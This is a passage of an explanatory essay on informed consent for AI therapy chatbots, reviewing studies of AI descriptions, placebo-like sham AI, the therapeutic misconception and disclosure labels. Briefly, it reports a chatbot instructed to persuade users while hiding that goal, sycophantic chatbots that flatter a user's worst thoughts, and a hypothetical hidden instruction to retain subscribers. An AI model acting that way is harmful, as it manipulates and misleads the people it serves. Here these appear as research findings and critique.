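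The drawback of low-competence descriptions is that they make people less willing to try the bot. In a separate study, 80 people only read a description and rated how likely they were to try the bot. High-competence descriptions scored 2.95 out of 5 and low-competence ones 1.5. Suggesting warmth also increased interest, and the professional assistant, described as both warm and competent, scored highest at 3.35.

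People give consent when they sign up, which is when a company has the most reason to exaggerate. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could attract users with a high-competence metaphor, then lower their expectations as soon as the conversation begins, for example by having the bot mention that it is still learning. That may be harmless for a travel bot, but a therapy service that did the same would be getting consent based on a description it corrected only afterward. On Dougherty's account, a correction about a major risk would come too late for the original consent, and the service would have to ask for consent again.

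The groups were small, with 20 people for each metaphor in the sign-up study. The task, planning an imaginary trip, took about 15 minutes and involved nothing private. A patient disappointed by a chatbot described as a "professional" might give up on it, as the travel results suggest, but might also conclude that therapy doesn't work for them.

### Help from an AI that did nothing

The bot in Khadpe and colleagues' study did something useful, but other researchers have given people a sham AI that does nothing, much as a medical trial gives some patients a pill with no active ingredient.

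Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI, which did not actually exist, would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. In the second of two experiments, the 75 people in the final analysis tried 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without. They expected to solve about 24 with its help and 21 without. They actually solved about 24 in each case (61.2% with the supposed AI and 60.8% without), but afterwards they still thought they had done better with it.

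The effect does not always occur. In the first experiment, people read about three versions of the task but each worked with only one. The webcam AI did not clearly raise expectations, but a simpler sham system that supposedly made the puzzles easier after mistakes did raise them.

People who expected a larger benefit from the webcam AI also tended to gain more with it (a correlation of 0.28). Their confidence may have helped them. Practice could also explain some of the correlation, because people who used the AI in the second half would probably score better and would have good reason to expect that.

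Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, told about half of their 64 participants that an AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. They told the others that it was reliable and improved performance. Both groups expected to do better with the AI at a task that involved telling similar letters apart, and an online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. A statistical model of people's answers and reaction times suggested that they took in information faster when they believed the AI was on, so, unlike in the puzzle study, their belief may have slightly changed what they did.

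These participants had no direct evidence that the AI was useful, and a warning didn't change their minds. Someone who reads that a therapy chatbot can make people feel worse might still assume it will help them. However, describing the AI as manipulative in the mental health experiment did reduce trust, so people don't ignore every negative statement about an AI.

In the most recent of these sham studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected a computer mouse to work better when they thought it had AI support. They did no better with it and, unlike Kosch and colleagues' puzzle solvers, did not think afterwards that they had. The researchers suggest that people know a mouse too well for the label to affect how they judge it after use. A patient with low mood can't tell whether a chatbot is helping as quickly as a mouse user can see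 whether they have hit a target, so an inflated expectation of the chatbot could last longer.

### Explaining an app that seems impossible

In *Explaining the inexplicable*, Masters, Smith and colleagues (2024) showed people MagicApp, which seemed impossibly intelligent but secretly relied on human input, and asked them to explain it. The researchers interpreted the answers using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain the same thing in different ways. For example, one person might say that a chess computer moved its queen because it wanted to win, and another that its programmers had designed it to pick the highest-scoring move.

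Masters and colleagues suggest that when an AI is hard to explain, people may turn away from explanations that refer to a mind and towards explanations of how it functions. If this tentative conclusion is right, people who find an AI app baffling or even magical may still treat it as a machine, without thinking that it understands or cares about them.

Treating MagicApp as a machine would not have revealed how it worked, because a person was secretly involved. In the Searchlight poll, 6% believed that a human writes a chatbot's answers. They were wrong about ordinary chatbots, but would have been roughly right about MagicApp and entirely right about Khadpe and colleagues' travel bot. A therapy app that worked this way would wrong a user like Rosa, who confides in it because she thinks no human is there. The MagicApp experiment tested how people explain a strange system, so it doesn't show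 whether they would accept help from it.

### When a false belief may be part of the help

Suppose the clinic tells the man with low mood that the chatbot cares about him. He trusts it more and thinks better of its advice. If some of the benefit depends on that belief, the clinic could make his treatment less effective by telling him the truth.

Pataranutaporn told ASU News (*Friend or foe?*) that the placebo effect in medicine had inspired the chatbot study. MIT News reports that the researchers would like to apply their findings to mental health treatment, where believing that an AI is empathetic could benefit users. One of them, Pattie Maes, also suggested that people should hear more about AI's errors and biases before they use it, which a clinic might struggle to do while also encouraging them to believe the AI is empathetic.

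So far, there is little evidence that the belief improves anyone's health. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people whether the advice was effective, but half an hour is too short to find out. The puzzle study shows that people can feel helped when their performance hasn't changed. That difference matters less for low mood, because the treatment is supposed to change how a person feels. Kosch and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 medical studies to support the view that placebos affect what patients report more than what doctors can measure. If so, a patient's belief could plausibly affect the results of a course for low mood.

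Lying to get consent would be unacceptable even if it had a real benefit. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a clinic that falsely told the man the chatbot cared about him, to persuade him to sign up, would be controlling his decision, as Dr Llewellyn controlled Miguel's when she hid a risk from him. If the clinic never made that claim but knows that many patients believe it and decide on that basis, it should correct them, as Dr Singh should have done.

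It may be possible to correct the belief that a program has feelings and keep most of the benefit. Expecting a course to help is a separate belief, which a clinic with good trial results can encourage honestly. Doctors have tested something similar by giving placebos openly. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave some of their 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome pills that they described as inert, like sugar pills, and told them that such pills had improved symptoms in clinical studies. After three weeks, 59% of those given the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given no treatment.

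This suggests that patients can benefit, or at least report a benefit, without being deceived about what a pill contains. The trial doesn't show whether telling patients the truth reduced the benefit, because no group took the same pills believing they were a real drug. Patients also rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had received pills, so some of the difference may come from a wish to give an encouraging answer.

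Applying this result to chatbots involves further guesswork. In one respect, honesty should reduce the benefit less with a chatbot than with a sugar pill, because the chatbot's exercises might help even someone who thinks of it as plain software, while the pill has no active ingredient. But honesty could also reduce it more, because patients may need to feel that something is listening before they will write about their problems, and swallowing a pill requires no such feeling. Researchers could test this by offering the same six-week chatbot course with two truthful introductions, one neutral and one stressing the evidence that it works, and measuring patients' moods throughout.

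The comparison with placebos is also of little use for judging safety, because nobody relies on a sugar pill to notice that they are getting worse. If a patient believes that a caring chatbot will spot a relapse, the clinic needs to correct that belief, even if that makes the exercises feel less comforting. The man could reasonably ask not to hear how the chatbot works, but on Dougherty's account he would still have to know that it might miss a relapse.

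### What participants understood and agreed to

Because the researchers assigned descriptions at random, they can show that a description changed people's expectations or ratings. They did not set out to study consent, and their measures leave most of it out. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people what the chatbot's motive was, whether they would recommend it and whether they wanted to talk to it again, but not what it could get wrong or who could read the messages. Khadpe and colleagues' sign-up study came closest to measuring a decision to accept an AI's help, but participants said only how likely they were to try a bot they never used. Axios points out that the mental health experiment covered a single session, so the effect of a description might fade, or grow, over a six-week course.

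Kosch and colleagues gave participants a false description of an AI, then tested their comprehension with three multiple-choice questions about the study and the supposed AI. About a fifth got at least one question wrong, even though they had just read the description, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The results therefore apply to people who understood what they read, a group that would exclude many patients who scroll past an app's introduction.

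Participants in these studies agreed to take part before they knew that the AI was a sham, and the researchers did not treat that agreement as enough. Kosch and colleagues told people the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data, while Kloft and colleagues asked for consent again. A therapy service that attracted users by saying its chatbot cared about them could take the same steps, but by then users might already have told the chatbot things they would not have shared if they had thought of it as a machine.

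## What medical consent studies show about misunderstanding and health literacy

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what patients and parents had understood about clinical trials. On average, 67% understood the risks and side effects. If a third of the people who signed up for a therapy chatbot didn't understand its risks, that would be about normal for medical research, so poor understanding of AI services needn't be caused by anything specific to AI.

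### How much people understand about clinical trials

The table gives the averages from Tam and colleagues for ten items, with the range in which the true average probably lies.

| What people understood | Share | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 76% | 71–80% |
| They were taking part in research | 75% | 69–80% |
| The possible benefits | 74% | 65–81% |
| The purpose of the study | 70% | 64–75% |
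| The risks and side effects | 67% | 57–75% |
| Confidentiality | 66% | 55–76% |
| They could get other treatment if they left | 64% | 54–73% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 55% | 43–65% |
| What a placebo is | 53% | 38–68% |
| Randomisation: chance decides who gets which treatment | 52% | 41–63% |

In the review, more people seemed to understand the risks than could name one. The two figures come from different studies, but the gap fits the review's finding that people did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. A tick-box quiz at the end of an app's sign-up page would probably make users look better informed than they are.

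Understanding varies widely between trials, which the averages don't show. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people with questionnaires. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine study to 96% in part of an American one. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants understood that joining was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural ones. The studies also used different questions and tested people at different times, some within an hour of consent and one up to five years later.

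Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years, despite researchers' many attempts to improve consent. They suggest that understanding may already be as good as it can get, that trials may have become harder to explain, or that researchers may not have tried hard enough. They also accept that they may have had too little data to detect an improvement, which seems quite possible given how wide the ranges are.

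As with AI, people's confidence is a poor guide to what they know. In the Argentine study, 51% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on a test of it.

Most of this research concerns trials, and ordinary treatment could be easier to understand because it involves no placebo or randomisation. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in routine care probably understand no more than trial participants, because researchers may explain things more thoroughly than doctors. Their guess is reasonable, but they offer no data for it.

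The few figures on ordinary treatment are hard to compare. In *Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety*, a trial with elderly patients awaiting a heart-valve procedure, the control group answered 11.3 of 14 multiple-choice questions correctly, which is better than most of the trial averages. Participants in a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, scored 6.81 out of 8 on a standard scenario, though the researchers warn that their test has no established pass mark. A review of surgical patients in Ethiopia, *Patient knowledge of surgical informed consent and shared decision-making process*, counted anyone who scored below the average as having poor knowledge, so even a very well-informed group would include many patients with "poor" knowledge.

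### Understanding "random" and expecting an exception

Some people understand every fact about a trial and still misunderstand what will happen to them. In the early 1980s, the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and the sociologist Charles Lidz interviewed people who had joined psychiatric studies. Many wrongly believed that the study aimed to do what was best for each patient, a mistake the team named the therapeutic misconception.

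Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, describes one of the interviews. A college-educated 25-year-old woman had joined a trial that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. Without prompting, she described the three groups and explained that assignment would be random. The interviewer then asked how her own medication would be selected. She said she had no idea, added, "I hope it isn’t by chance", and suggested that each person would probably get the medication they needed. She correctly defined "random" as a lottery but, after wondering aloud whether this study used one, decided that it didn't.

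Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) report in *False hopes and best data* that people who understood randomisation and placebos often still believed they would get the treatment most likely to help them. According to Psychiatric News, the team found that 60% of 88 participants in psychiatric research did not know that treatments were assigned at random, and 40% expected their clinical needs to decide which treatment they got.

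A participant may not know about random assignment because nobody mentioned it or because the form buried it. The woman had heard about it and remembered it, but she didn't apply it to herself. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a widely used test of consent, scores "understanding", which is grasping the information about the study, separately from "appreciation", which is grasping what it implies for one's own situation. She would have scored well on understanding and badly on appreciation.

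### Measuring the misconception

To find out how common therapeutic misconception was outside psychiatry, the team interviewed 225 people who had volunteered for one of 44 studies of conditions such as cancer, asthma and depression. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) explains the procedure. Interviewers talked to each person for 30 to 45 minutes, usually on the day they had consented, and the researchers compared the person's beliefs with the written consent form. They counted an expectation of benefit as a mistake only if the benefit was medically impossible or inconsistent with the study's design, and they did not count hoping for a benefit.

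*Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) reports that, of 225 participants, 31% wrongly believed the study would tailor treatment to their needs, 51% had unreasonable beliefs about benefit, and 62% made at least one of these mistakes.

The 62% may include people who accurately remembered what someone told them. The team had no record of what staff said aloud, and Grisso notes that a study's protocol, consent form and spoken explanation were often inconsistent. If a doctor told a patient that the study would find the right dose for her, the doctor caused the misconception. On Bromwich and Millum's account, that would be a failure of disclosure, and rewriting the form wouldn't fix it.

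Dunn and colleagues' own study comes closer to ruling this out. They recruited 87 people aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or a related disorder. A staff member read each of them a one-page description of an invented trial, explained anything unclear, and gave them a copy to look at. Everyone had the relevant facts, but 69% got at least one of six true-or-false questions wrong. The three hardest questions were those whose correct answer was "false", so some people may just have tended to agree with whatever statement they were given. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers asked 21 participants to explain their answers, those who had answered wrongly gave clearer signs of a real misconception.

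A later questionnaire measured the misconception more quickly than full interviews, but less accurately. Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, asked people in real trials to respond to ten statements and compared their answers with full interviews. The questionnaire identified 72% of those whose interviews showed a misconception, but also wrongly identified 39% of the others. It is therefore useful for comparing groups but can't establish whether a particular patient has misunderstood.

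The interviews found a misconception in about half of the participants, but this figure depends on how misconception is defined. Psychiatric News reports that 35% were mistaken about benefit and only 15% about the purpose of the study. A consensus definition in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* excludes overestimated benefit and covers only the failure to understand that research exists to produce general knowledge. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes a similar distinction by Horng and Grady, who use "misestimation" for getting the odds wrong. They consider a misconception always an ethical problem because the person has mistaken one kind of activity for another, while the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and on the person. For example, it is serious if a violinist badly underestimates the risk of nerve damage in her fingertips.

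### Why a clear form may not help

*Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?* (2015) argues that the misconception arises mainly because researchers and participants think about trials differently, not because of poor disclosure or incompetent patients. Researchers think about a trial as a way of testing a treatment, while most participants think about it in terms of their own illness. Participants fit new facts into the picture they already have, as Kempton's thermostat owner Bill did with his parents' furnace.

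Patients also have good reason for their expectation, because most doctors they have met were trying to help them. Researchers sometimes encourage it too. Appelbaum pointed out that they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials acronyms such as BEST, MIRACL and MAGIC. Even if a consent form explains random assignment accurately, a name like these could lead a patient to expect a benefit.

This account is plausible, and the woman's interview illustrates it well, but interviews can't show how often prior expectations cause the misunderstanding. Someone who tells an interviewer that the doctors will choose the best drug for them may have reinterpreted the form, skimmed it or forgotten it.

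### Patients who took virtual reality for an objective test

*Virtual reality-assisted assessment of paranoid ideation in forensic psychiatric inpatients* (Hedström, Wallinius and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Swedish study that found a similar mistake about a technology. The researchers put ten patients from a secure psychiatric clinic into a virtual supermarket and a virtual bus to see whether a psychiatrist could use their reactions to assess paranoia. A research assistant explained the study in person and in writing. The researchers repeatedly described it as a pilot that could not diagnose anyone, and said they would not pass individual results to the patients' psychiatrists.

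Three of the ten patients nevertheless saw the system as an "objective" measure of their mental health. Some disagreed with their diagnosis and hoped the study would re-examine it. Others feared the headset would detect the first signs of a new psychotic episode. The same belief could therefore have led one patient to join and another to stay away.

The belief was wrong about this system. The virtual shoppers moved at random, so one patient might have someone stand uncomfortably close while another met nobody. Patients' paranoia ratings in the supermarket were not significantly related to their scores on the standard measures. People who think of AI as a robot might make a similar mistake about a chatbot that asks about their mood.

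A study of ten people can establish very little. Even if they had been a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. They were far from random, since nine had a psychotic disorder and all were in compulsory care, where a diagnosis can affect a person's freedom. Another 13 eligible patients did not take part, and the researchers don't know how they differed. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients would have trusted a paper questionnaire less. It also involved virtual reality rather than AI.

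The patients may have got the idea from others, since Hedström and colleagues report that the psychiatrists who referred them had similar expectations. A clinician who shares a patient's mistake about a new technology can't correct it.

### The same misconception with a therapy chatbot

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, extend the idea of therapeutic misconception to people who overestimate how far a mental health chatbot can provide therapy. They describe four ways in which it could arise:

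1. Marketing. A company can disclaim therapy and suggest it on the same page. The website of the chatbot Woebot stated that it should "not replace clinical care", but also that traditional care "is not always there when it's needed".
2. A bond with the chatbot. Some users felt that Woebot was "a real person that showed concern", although it reminded them that it wasn't.
3. Bias. A chatbot may work less well for groups that its developers left out of the training data, and a user from one of those groups may expect it to work as well for them as for anyone else.
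4. A false sense of independence. Users may believe they are choosing to manage their own mental health when the real reason they are using a chatbot is that they can't get other care.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon argue for this view, but they did not measure how many users have the misconception or whether any of the four causes produces it. The first cause has some support from the experiment in which people rated a chatbot's advice more highly after hearing that it cared about them. The third, a biased chatbot, creates a misconception only if the user expects the chatbot to be unbiased. The fourth would be the hardest to test, because a user can know that she would have seen a human therapist if she could afford one and still be right to think that the chatbot is her best option.

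Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's main example is an invented patient, Jane, who has lost her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy. Her therapist suggests a chatbot that will track her mood, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and send an alert if she gets much worse. When Jane later becomes suicidal, the chatbot offers exercises and helplines and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed by the chatbot's limited replies. They conclude that she had wrongly expected it to do what her therapist did.

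Jane's disappointment doesn't prove she had misunderstood. The chatbot did what the therapist said it would, and Jane may have known its limits but found them hard to bear in a crisis. If she thought it would replace therapy, she was partly right, because the plan was for her to stop seeing her therapist every week. To establish that she had misunderstood, someone would have had to ask her at the start what she expected to happen if she became suicidal.

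Under Horng and Grady's distinction, overrating a chatbot's skill is mostly a misestimation, while mistakes about privacy are closer to the original therapeutic misconception. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that doctors' duties of confidentiality may not apply to a chatbot. A user who assumes they do because the exercises look like therapy has misunderstood what kind of relationship they are in.

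### What health literacy explains

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions. It very likely affects consent, but there is little direct evidence. None of the 14 studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested health literacy. Researchers more often record education, which is only a rough substitute because a highly educated person can still struggle to understand a medicine label.

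In Tam and colleagues' analysis, people with less education were less likely to know that they were in a study, that they could leave it, or what placebos and randomisation were. Education had no clear effect on whether they understood the risks or could name one. In a vaccine study in Mali and the United States, literacy was not a significant factor in understanding, although most of the Malian adults gave a fingerprint because they could not sign. The researchers had originally designed the questionnaire to teach participants, so those who couldn't read may have had more help than usual.

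Dunn and colleagues' study and the one with 225 volunteers both found that less educated people are also more prone to the therapeutic misconception. But most of the 225 volunteers had the misconception, even though they averaged 14 years of schooling. The woman who could define "random" had been to college. Better health literacy would help patients understand what a form says about a chatbot, but they could still believe that their own case was an exception.

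Tam and colleagues found that older participants were more likely to know that they were in a study and could leave it. Among the 225 volunteers, however, older people were more likely to have the misconception. Although these results come from different groups, they suggest that people can know the facts without applying them correctly, so a clinic shouldn't treat a good score on the facts as proof that a patient understands the overall situation.

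### Trials of better explanations

Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which improved consent forms and longer discussions significantly increased understanding, while multimedia did not. They conclude that a readable, well-laid-out form and a proper conversation may improve understanding more than complex methods do.

Some newer formats have nevertheless worked well. In the heart-valve trial, the 153 patients who received a comic-style explanation answered an average of 12.8 of 14 questions correctly, compared with 11.3 for the 148 who did not. The difference was large, at about one standard deviation. Patients with impaired cognition gained 1.8 points and the others gained 1.0, perhaps because the others had less room to improve. The comic group also became less anxious.

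Results for electronic consent are weaker, and putting a form on a screen doesn't by itself make it clearer. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* found 20 studies that compared people's understanding after electronic and paper consent. In every study, people either understood more after electronic consent or showed no significant difference, but some of the studies counted as showing better understanding did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

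These trials mostly tested whether people had taken in facts. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tried to change the assumptions people use to interpret the facts. They randomly assigned 154 patients to watch a standard consent presentation for an invented trial, either alone or after a 12-minute narrated slideshow about why trials are designed as they are. The slideshow explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that they use random assignment and fixed doses to get valid results, not to improve anyone's care.

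On a scale from 10 to 50, the slideshow group scored 24.9 for therapeutic misconception and the others scored 30.9. This 6-point gap is about half a standard deviation, equivalent to correcting two or three of the ten answers. The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the slideshow group, which would reduce the gap to 4.5 points, slightly below the 5 points the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful difference. The benefit did not clearly depend on education. Many people in the slideshow group must still have had the misconception. The researchers also tested everyone straight afterwards, and the effect may fade over time.

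Correcting the misconception did not clearly make people less willing to join the trial. About 52% of the slideshow group said they would join, compared with 56% of the others, though a study of this size could have missed a drop of 15 percentage points. People who would join and people who would not had almost identical misconception scores (27.9 and 27.8). The misconception may therefore have mattered little to most decisions about this hypothetical trial, just as George's belief that his chatbot was a genie mattered little to his. Patients facing the risks of a real trial might have answered differently.

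Another remedy is teach-back, in which the patient explains the proposal in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. Neither the comic trial nor the slideshow trial compared people who did this with people who didn't, so they can't show how much it would add. The lower scores on open questions suggest that it would reveal mistakes that a tick-box quiz misses. But the clinician has to ask about the patient's own case. The woman in the drug trial could explain randomisation, but she revealed her mistake when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen.

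### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Users of an ordinary therapy app need to understand the risks, the alternatives and who can see their information. About a third of participants in medical trials failed to understand each of these, and people who click through an app's terms on their own are unlikely to do better. Trial participants had the most trouble with placebos and randomisation, which these users don't need to understand.

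People could understand less about what they are consenting to when the help comes from AI. A patient who consents to a medical procedure usually talks to a clinician, who may notice a misunderstanding, but someone using an app may have nobody to talk to. A company can also change its model or instructions halfway through a six-week course, whereas a procedure stays much the same after the patient consents. And a surgeon can often tell a patient how frequently an operation goes wrong, but a chatbot's operator may have no such figure.

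Tam and colleagues found that people were less likely to understand confidentiality or be able to name a risk the later they were tested. Rosa might remember on the first day that staff can read her messages, but forget by the fourth week, when she decides to write about her affair.

Other differences favour the chatbot. Its user can stop at any point, while a patient can't reconsider halfway through an operation. She may also notice some of its limits, such as repetitive advice, before they do much harm, though she may not learn that it misses relapses until she has one.

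The medical studies also provide little evidence about people who refuse help because of a mistaken belief. Tam and colleagues found too few studies of people who had turned down a trial to analyse them separately. Most research of this kind would miss someone who refuses a chatbot course because he thinks it can only recite a script.

The therapeutic misconception probably applies to AI better than any particular percentage does, because it shows how people can know a fact without applying it to themselves. Maya could read that the chatbot misses some relapses, repeat this correctly, and still expect it to notice hers. But her mistake may be harder to correct with a single video. Most people with the therapeutic misconception have roughly the same wrong idea, that a trial works like ordinary care, so Christopher and colleagues could write one slideshow for all of them, but people bring many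 different ideas to a chatbot. A video that convinced Maya the chatbot was only software could leave Rosa even surer that no human would read what she wrote.

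## Tests of ways to tell people what an AI is and does

A clinic that offers a therapy chatbot has to describe it to people who arrive with different mistaken ideas about it. The shortest notice is that the chatbot is an AI. In experiments, that notice makes people slightly more wary of written medical advice, but it has almost no effect on people who are already talking to a chatbot, because nearly all of them know it is an AI. More specific notices can have larger effects. However, most researchers have measured how people feel about an AI after reading a notice, and few have tested what people understood.

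### That it is an AI

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four short exchanges in which a patient asked for medical advice, for example about giving up smoking. Everyone read the same replies, but the researchers told some participants that a doctor had written them, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together. In fact, the researchers had generated the replies with ChatGPT 3.5 and edited them, and a doctor had checked them.

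Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, ran a similar test with 1,455 people, nearly all past or current patients of a health system in North Carolina. Participants rated replies to messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some replies and GPT-3.5 wrote others. The researchers varied the stated author separately from the actual one, so some labels were false. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a physician described in some versions as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

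| Study | Comparison | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Advice from an AI or from a doctor | Ratings of the AI's reliability and empathy were at least 0.2 standard deviations lower, and willingness to follow its advice at least 0.3 lower |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Message said to come from an AI or from a clinician | 78% were satisfied with the AI's message and 82% with the clinician's |
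| *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* | Physician who uses AI, or no mention of AI | Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 for AI in administration and 3.15 for AI in treatment |

These effects on attitudes are modest. The label made no difference to how easy people said the advice was to understand, though Reis and colleagues did not test comprehension. People were also about as curious about the supposed service under either label, despite the lower ratings. When they thought it was an AI, 18.5% saved a link to it, compared with 19.3% when they thought a doctor ran it.

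The patients in North Carolina rated the AI's drafts 0.30 points higher than the doctors' on a five-point scale, whichever author the label named. Naming an AI lowered ratings by only 0.13 points compared with naming a clinician. Despite this drop, Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source. People who saw no label gave about the same ratings as people who thought a clinician had written to them, so patients may assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise.

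The researchers then asked which of five disclosures people preferred. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It is reassuring but vague, and a patient could take "automated tools" to mean a spellchecker. A clinic that chose its notice by popularity could therefore fail to tell patients that AI helped write the message.

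A label matters much less when people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one before and during the chat. In both groups, 98–99% correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

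*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) also found that a basic AI disclosure changed none of the measured perceptions. This fits with the medical results, where readers learned something new from the label because a letter from a clinic could have come from a doctor.

The notice conveys part of one material fact, what produces the reply. That would matter a great deal to the 6% in the Searchlight poll who thought that a human writes a chatbot's answers. It can also affect people's choices. The preference reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* suggests that people care who is responding as well as how good the response is. But Maya, George and Rosa all know that they are using an AI, and the notice doesn't correct their mistakes about what an AI does.

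### How it works, and on whose instructions

Explaining in general terms how an AI works may not change people's ideas about it much either. In the 2025 experiment, short videos presenting language models as machines did not change which mental abilities people thought the models had. So a clinic can't assume that a brief video explanation will stop Maya from expecting the chatbot to sense a relapse.

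There is better evidence for telling people about a chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a further group of participants the AI label and their chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade people to support a named policy, using facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. People who had read the instructions argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative. Their awareness that someone had tried to persuade them was also 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale.

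The notice comes close to correcting George's idea of a genie that obeys only its user, because the instructions plainly came from somebody else. The awareness measure also comes closer to measuring comprehension than a trust rating does, though the researchers did not ask people to explain whose instructions the chatbot followed. The notice would not correct the look-up idea, because someone could read every instruction and still believe that the chatbot was fetching its facts from a database.

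The campaign in the experiment had something to hide, but a therapy company might instruct its chatbot to offer breathing exercises and give a crisis number. Reading those instructions could make a patient trust the chatbot more. A company could also publish the harmless instructions and leave out the one that keeps people subscribing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that the accuracy of such a notice depends on the company's honesty, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

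Therapy also involves some persuasion. If the man with low mood believes that getting up isn't worth the effort, a good course is meant to change his mind. A notice that halved the chatbot's influence might make the exercises less useful, although the political result may not apply to help that a person has asked for. The experiment can't show whether the notice would put people off starting, because every participant had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

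### How often it errs

Many AI services display a warning that the system can make mistakes, but the warning doesn't include an error rate. Maya could accept it completely and still believe that the chatbot would notice if she relapsed, because she may think of mistakes as wrong dates or clumsy phrases.

General disclaimers may also do little to reduce trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes trust in advisory texts as generally high whichever disclaimer people saw. On average, participants rated the texts 3.94 out of 5 for trust and 4.04 for how likely they were to be correct, though they said the disclaimers had moderately influenced them. The averages come from 378 responses, but each person could contribute several, so there were fewer participants than responses.

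More specific warnings have a slightly larger effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI* tested labels about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The labels lowered people's trust in the AI's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11, which is below the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The labels hardly changed the influence of the AI's advice, which matters more than trust ratings when a therapy chatbot agrees too readily with a patient's worst thoughts.

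A warning also leaves people to work out which replies are wrong, and they may judge by whether a reply sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 US adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice most credible, but whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its supposed source, and sometimes more.

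All the advice about diet and chest pain was accurate. One of the surprising replies recommended treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People doubted surprising advice more when the stakes were higher. A person who has just read "this AI can make mistakes" might therefore reject a correct but surprising answer and accept a false one that sounds sensible.

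An error rate for the specific task would be more useful. A therapy company, for example, could give the share of worsening patients its chatbot missed in testing. In the earlier study of AI devices in health care, people trusted a device more when told it performed well, so they don't ignore performance figures. But readers would still need to apply the figure to their own case, which the woman in the psychiatric drug trial failed to do with random assignment.

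### Where the data go

Users often judge an AI service's privacy without reading anything about it. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, and did not mention privacy when recruiting them. Fourteen had chosen a tool mainly because it was popular, and ten of those took popularity as a sign of better protection. One user felt fairly safe with ChatGPT because everyone else would share any problem they had with it.

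Cao and colleagues also describe earlier research which found that people who use ChatGPT for their mental health often wrongly assume it complies with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. Many also mistakenly think that deleting their data, or opting out of training, removes what a model has already learned from it.

Some researchers have suggested short labels modelled on the nutrition facts on food, so that people needn't read a full privacy policy. The interviewees sketched their own designs and wanted independent evaluations and information they could open when they needed it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) studied AI labels resembling energy ratings and the Nutri-Score, a grade on the front of some European food packets. Participants valued the labels but had difficulty with the technical content. The researchers recruited through social media, which probably attracted people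 who already liked the idea. Participants may also have been polite about the labels because the researchers had designed them.

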